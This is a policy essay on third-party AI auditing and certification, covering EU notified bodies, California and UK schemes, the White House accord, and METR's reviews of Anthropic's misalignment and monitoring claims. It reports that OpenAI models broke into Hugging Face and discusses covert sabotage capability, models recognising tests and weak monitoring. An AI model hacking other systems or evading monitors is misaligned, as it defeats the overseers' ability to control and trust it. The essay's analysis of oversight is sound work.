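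Bodies that already certify a product may temporarily cover its AI requirements too, but they must obtain designation under the AI Act within a transition period. This temporary coverage reduces the risk that a medical device will have a certifier for its hardware but none for its software. During the transition, however, a body that knows infusion pumps well might approve a machine-learning component it does not understand. An authority could limit this risk by reviewing each body's first few AI assessments before providers sell the products.

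### Other institutions

California's SB 813, introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would have let the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI systems. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill stalled in committee that year. Fathom, a non-profit that backed it, has promoted similar legislation in other states, calling the certifiers "independent verification organisations".

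In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji and three colleagues proposed a national board to oversee AI auditors, drawing on the American board that inspects financial auditors. They focused mainly on outsiders, such as researchers and journalists, who audit a system without a contract with its maker. The board could accredit these outsiders and help them get access, and a national incident reporting system would help identify which systems need an audit.

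The UK government published a plan for third-party AI assurance in September 2025. It planned to bring together professional and industry bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills auditors need and work out what information auditors should receive. This work would be the basis for certifying or registering individual professionals later. The plan also included an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

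| | Who licenses the auditor | Who pays | Legal benefit to the company | What happens to a bad auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notified bodies | A national authority | The provider | It may sell a product that needs a certificate | The authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation |
| SB 813 | California's attorney general | Mainly the developer | Some protection in injury and property lawsuits | The attorney general could revoke its licence |
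| Oversight board | The board | Not settled; depends on the type of audit | None | It could lose its accreditation |
| UK plan | Nobody at first; possibly a professional body later | The client | None | It could lose a future certification but keep working |

The California model resembles what the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call "regulatory markets". The government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators, which compete to achieve them. In theory, these regulators can pay for scarce expertise and update their methods faster than a legislature can.

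Competition can also reward leniency. If two licensed organisations offer the same legal protection, a developer has reason to choose the less strict one. The state would have to notice the leniency and revoke that organisation's licence, which requires good information about harm. It could get this information for hiring software by comparing how certified tools treat different groups of applicants, but evidence about rare catastrophes might come too late.

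Legal protection for certified companies could also leave victims worse off. The women sued TÜV largely because the manufacturer had no money. Under a scheme like SB 813, the developer might have plenty of money but a strong defence, while the certifier might owe the victim nothing. If a law limits claims against certified developers, it should let victims claim against careless certifiers and require certifiers to carry enough insurance to pay those claims.

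The UK's approach avoids this problem because it gives companies no legal protection. It could improve the skills of auditors who want to do good work, but it does less about auditors who don't. The scheme is voluntary, so a company that wants a favourable report could hire an auditor outside it, and many of the company's customers might not know the difference.

An oversight board seems the most useful addition to any of these systems, provided it can inspect auditors' work and punish failures. American inspectors found deficiencies in financial audits that licensing alone would not have revealed. A board would still need a law requiring companies to have audits or admit outside auditors, because accreditation alone does not give auditors access to a company's files.

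### Fees and delay

Good data on certification costs is scarce. Only 16 of the 53 notified bodies in the Austrian institute's survey, which also covers diagnostic tests, had a system that could report them. Small firms have the most at stake, since about 90 per cent of medical device clients of known size are small or medium-sized.

Suppose an AI assessment costs €50,000. That is 0.5 per cent of annual turnover for a CV company with sales of €10 million, but 5 per cent for a start-up with sales of €1 million. The AI Act calls for lower fees for smaller providers. But if most clients are small, the few large ones cannot subsidise them much, so either the state would have to cover the shortfall or assessments would have to be less thorough.

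Delay could cost a start-up far more than the fee. If it spends €100,000 a month and cannot sell its product during a 15-month assessment, it needs €1.5 million to survive, which is most or all of what a typical start-up in the appliedAI Institute for Europe's sample had raised. A large company could cover those months with its other sales, so mandatory certification might protect established companies from new competitors.

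These costs do not justify exempting every small provider, because a small company's software can reject as many applicants as a large company's. A regulator could reduce the costs by letting low-volume products go on sale after a quick review and requiring a full audit once they reach a certain number of people.

### A few large auditors

Auditors are harder to punish when few qualify. The 52 medical device bodies have about 260 clients each on average, and if one body lost its designation, all of its clients might need a new certifier. Closing one would have been even more disruptive when only 18 had qualified.

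When only a few firms can do the audits, authorities can become reluctant to punish one severely, as has happened in financial auditing. Arthur Andersen collapsed after its criminal conviction in 2002, leaving four firms to audit most of the largest companies. In 2005, one of the four, KPMG, admitted to criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue a conviction if it paid $456 million and met other conditions, partly because they were concerned about losing another large firm. An AI regulator will need penalties between a warning and closure, such as fines, a ban on taking new clients or paid rechecks of old audits.

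### Unequal capacity between countries

Third-party audits also depend on computing power, access to models and money, which vary widely between countries. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes, looking at who designed each test and who controlled the resources needed to run it.

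In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing, translated and labelled data in Kiswahili, and helped with the cybersecurity analysis. Singapore and the UK led the exercise and its main testing. The published record does not show Kenya running any of the models. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that Kenya might still have been able to repeat the test on its own.

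Across the African projects, evaluators who designed a test but did not control its resources were never more than partly independent. A cloud company or AI developer that offers free computing or model access can later withdraw it, so evaluators may soften their findings to keep it.

Poverty alone cannot explain the division of work in the joint tests, since most of the network's members are high-income countries. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Adan and colleagues classify even the EU's AI Office as having run tests that others designed.

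Countries that plan to rely on foreign certificates may be relying on tests that miss local forms of bias. An auditor in London could run a CV-screening tool thousands of times without knowing which surnames signal ethnicity in Kenya or which local qualifications employers value. Local researchers could write those tests, but they would also need the right to run them on the version sold in Kenya and publish the results. Several governments could share the cost by jointly funding and controlling a regional testing centre, whose access would not depend on the company it was testing.

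## How independent are the checks on frontier AI developers?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, mostly choose their own outside reviewers and decide what those reviewers may see. Neither California nor New York requires them to hire an auditor, and the EU's rules on outside evaluation have two wide exceptions. Six companies have promised the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but their promise does not define who qualifies. The best evidence of how outside review works comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its 2026 reviews of Anthropic were blunt, but Anthropic controlled METR's access and could remove material before publication.

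### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act obliges developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by deliberately attacking them, but the developers' own staff may do this. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary text from July 2025. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The evaluators need expertise in that risk, experience in testing models and good information security.

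The developer can go without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. It can also go without them if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any.

The developer decides whether either exception applies, and it can qualify more easily for the exception for a failed search by searching half-heartedly. An evaluator who is offered a few days of access under a strict confidentiality agreement may well decline, and the developer could then report that it found nobody. But it must explain the missing evaluation to the AI Office in its report on the model, and count it as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

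Signing the code is optional, and Meta refused in 2025. A company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it meets Article 55.

The EU can use a more independent check, in which the developer does not choose the evaluator. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the developer's documents leave its compliance unclear or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk.

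California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to hire a third-party auditor every year from 2026 to check whether they were meeting the bill's safety requirements. Each developer would have published the audit report with redactions and let the attorney general see the full text, but it would still have chosen and paid the auditor. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Without singling out the audits, he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

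For part of 2025, Wiener's next bill, SB 53, also required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The final law relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must state for each new frontier model how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require it to involve any.

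The attorney general can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. This makes the developer's promises legally enforceable, but it also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to promise little. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode accused Anthropic of something close to this. He objected that the company's separate "frontier compliance framework" was weaker than its voluntary safety policy and had no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the flexibility.

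New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows the Californian model and also does not require audits. An early draft required a yearly audit, but the bill's sponsors dropped the requirement before the legislature voted.

The US government has chosen voluntary measures. On his first day back in office in 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order, which required developers to share safety test results with the government. In June 2026 he signed an order creating a framework for reviewing frontier models before release, but developers may decline to join it, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

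### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed an agreement with the White House. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, are not among the signatories. The agreement is known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan. Each company undertakes to:

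- maintain controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, so that they do not hack into other systems
- have an internal team with enough authority to deal with the risks it finds
- bring in an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work
- have an independent committee of its board review the findings and the company's response

The September text set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those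 controls.

The date for the board committee is less firm. Under the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to "aim" to hold a committee meeting by the end of January.

The order of these dates is odd, because each company will hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards for the auditor to check. Each company will also write its own standards, so its auditor, like some auditors of the EU's online platforms, may confirm only that the company met its own target.

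The accord leaves most of the other terms to the companies too. It does not set qualifications for the auditor or define independence. As Stan points out, it also sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The companies have not promised to publish the results. A company could keep its word by hiring a friendly consultancy on 30 December, asking it to examine one model, and receiving a private report two years later.

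There is no stated penalty for a company that breaks its promise. When asked about misuse of the models, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would respond, but Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The omission matters because the commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and publicly promising an outside audit that never takes place might count as deception. The commission would have a harder time acting on a promise as loosely worded as this one.

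### The case for a voluntary scheme

Part of Trump's argument is that the models are so complex that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into" them, as he told reporters after the signing. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and called the agreement "morally binding". He expects the models to do good and law enforcement to deal with anyone who uses them for harm.

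The complexity is a reason to give outsiders more access and time, but it doesn't justify letting a company hire no auditor and face no consequence. Law enforcement after the event is also a poor remedy for the worst harms a frontier model could do, since some of them could not be undone.

The administration's better argument is speed. Congress was at an impasse on AI, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the proposals in an earlier House task force report had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology. A statute might have taken years, whereas the accord set a deadline for hiring auditors within about three months. Companies and auditors may also learn things in the first round that would improve a later law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House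 was considering whether to make it binding.

Legislators could learn from that first round only if somebody outside the companies sees the results. If the six reports go only to six board committees, Congress will know little more about frontier audits in 2028 than it does now. The government could easily fix this by asking for copies.

Critics doubt that any voluntary scheme can work while developers are racing one another. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks.

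### Auditors ask for rules

Two professional auditors of technology companies have asked for tighter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, calls the missing definition of an independent assessor a critical gap. Without one, she argues, two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She imagines a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, tests controls it helped design and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

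Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties before work starts, and independent review of the assessors' work. She also wants reports to state what the assessor left out, and requirements that smaller developers can afford to meet.

Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would protect the public and also protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing less.

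Both firms sell audits of this kind, as Fortune discloses in Desai's case, but that does not make them wrong. Sullivan's worry about undercutting fits what happened in Gujarat, where underpaid auditors often reported false readings. Still, a rule that only accredited firms may do the work would benefit established audit firms and could shut out small research groups that know more about models. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals are both necessary and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything.

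Her list also leaves the developer free to choose and pay its auditor. Gujarat changed this part of the arrangement, which audit firms have the least reason to complain about.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the catastrophic risks from its own models as of 15 July. The models included Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one, identified only as "Model 2", which Anthropic used internally. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, the company raised its rating for the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

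Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight claims. One is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning they could not do much serious harm without being noticed. Another is that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, given how Anthropic trained and tested the models. A third is that if some misalignment does exist, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic lists weaknesses in its argument, such as the chance that models recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this is not an independent opinion because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

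In October, METR reviewed the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of Anthropic's Risk Report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic had cut from the public one, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight".

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

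The reason for the rating matters more than the rating itself. A model that cannot carry out a long act of sabotage unnoticed is fairly safe whatever its aims are, but this reassurance no longer holds once a more capable model arrives. Good safeguards or a well-understood training process might carry over. Anthropic is also running out of ways to measure the limits it relies on. According to the report's section on AI that automates AI research, Anthropic's best task-based tests had become too easy for the models.

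After reading the withheld examples, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public who read all 186 pages would therefore have had too favourable an impression of the safeguards. Discovering this is probably the clearest benefit of letting an outsider see the internal text.

The reviewers had little means of confirming what Anthropic had written. They could point out where an argument did not support its conclusion, but they did not test the models, inspect the raw monitoring logs or question staff. A reviewer who reads only the company's account also cannot find a fault that the company has missed. For example, Anthropic disclosed in its risk report that a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

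The terms of the work let Anthropic veto METR's review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. METR made only small changes to wording and method after the company commented, and none altered a conclusion. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such a critical review to be published, but veto rights make published reviews hard to interpret as a group, because readers don't learn about the ones companies blocked.

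Money is a smaller concern than access. Donations provide most of METR's funding, and it has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free model access and computing credits. METR could lose its access if it offended a developer.

### More access, less to publish

In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's, and called on other frontier developers to do the same. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. In mid-October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic had given METR's researchers this access.

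On 5 November, METR published a high-access assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

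Anthropic's process is a form of self-classification, because the company writes its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. It had updated the threshold for automated research since its previous report. An outsider with enough data was able to question the company's decision on that threshold, which almost never happens with hiring software.

However, readers could not follow the outsider's reasoning. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that redactions had been made, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the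 important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, so another expert might have interpreted it differently.

METR published its October review in full but had seen little when it wrote it. In November it saw much more, but had to leave out most of what had persuaded it. Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions, because publishing methods that speed up AI research could accelerate the AI race. A government body with the right to read the full text could check METR's reasoning without publishing Anthropic's secrets. SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general that right for the audit reports the bill required.

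Redactions do not always seriously weaken a review. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot study of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Reviews can also change what a company publishes. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR issued an updated review that accounted for them.

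### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because METR is too close to Anthropic. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Under the rules for financial auditors, he thinks, METR would probably have to withdraw. He adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

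The personal ties are a fair concern, and METR deserves some credit for disclosing them. In its reviews, METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate, which is evidence that the ties have not silenced it. But friendship could also affect which questions an evaluator thinks to ask, and the reviews would not show that.

Gyges makes a stronger argument about authority. Amodei compared the new arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank alongside its employees. But a bank cannot remove its supervisors, because they are there by law, whereas METR is inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. Anthropic would embarrass itself if it ended the arrangement after a damaging report, but it would not break the law.

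Under the accord, other developers could choose a less frank evaluator with closer ties to them. METR's reviews therefore show what outside review can achieve when the company is willing and the reviewer is critical, but they probably don't represent the average review.

### Can staff talk to outside reviewers?

Employees often know about a problem before any reviewer does. According to Duball, the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and that the company ignored those concerns. An auditor who interviewed those employees in the spring might have heard about the concerns in time, but one who read only the documents management supplied probably would not have.

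On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

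The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and an employee can break a sensible rule while doing useful safety work. But even if the company's account is accurate, its remaining staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved an outside evaluator. Some will be more careful about what they tell future evaluators, including the auditor OpenAI has agreed to hire by the end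 of December.

The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 would not necessarily protect employees who speak to outside reviewers. They protect certain safety employees who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or people with the relevant responsibilities inside the company, but the law does not list private evaluators such as METR. The rules also cover serious dangers and violations, whereas a reviewer mostly needs frank opinions, such as an engineer's view that a monitoring system misses too much.

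Developers could settle much of this in their contracts with auditors. A contract could state which subjects staff may discuss, let the auditor choose whom to interview, and allow interviews without a manager present. It could also require the developer to tell the auditor if anyone is disciplined over contact with the audit team. The December commitments contain no such terms, but the six companies could still add them to the contracts they are about to sign.
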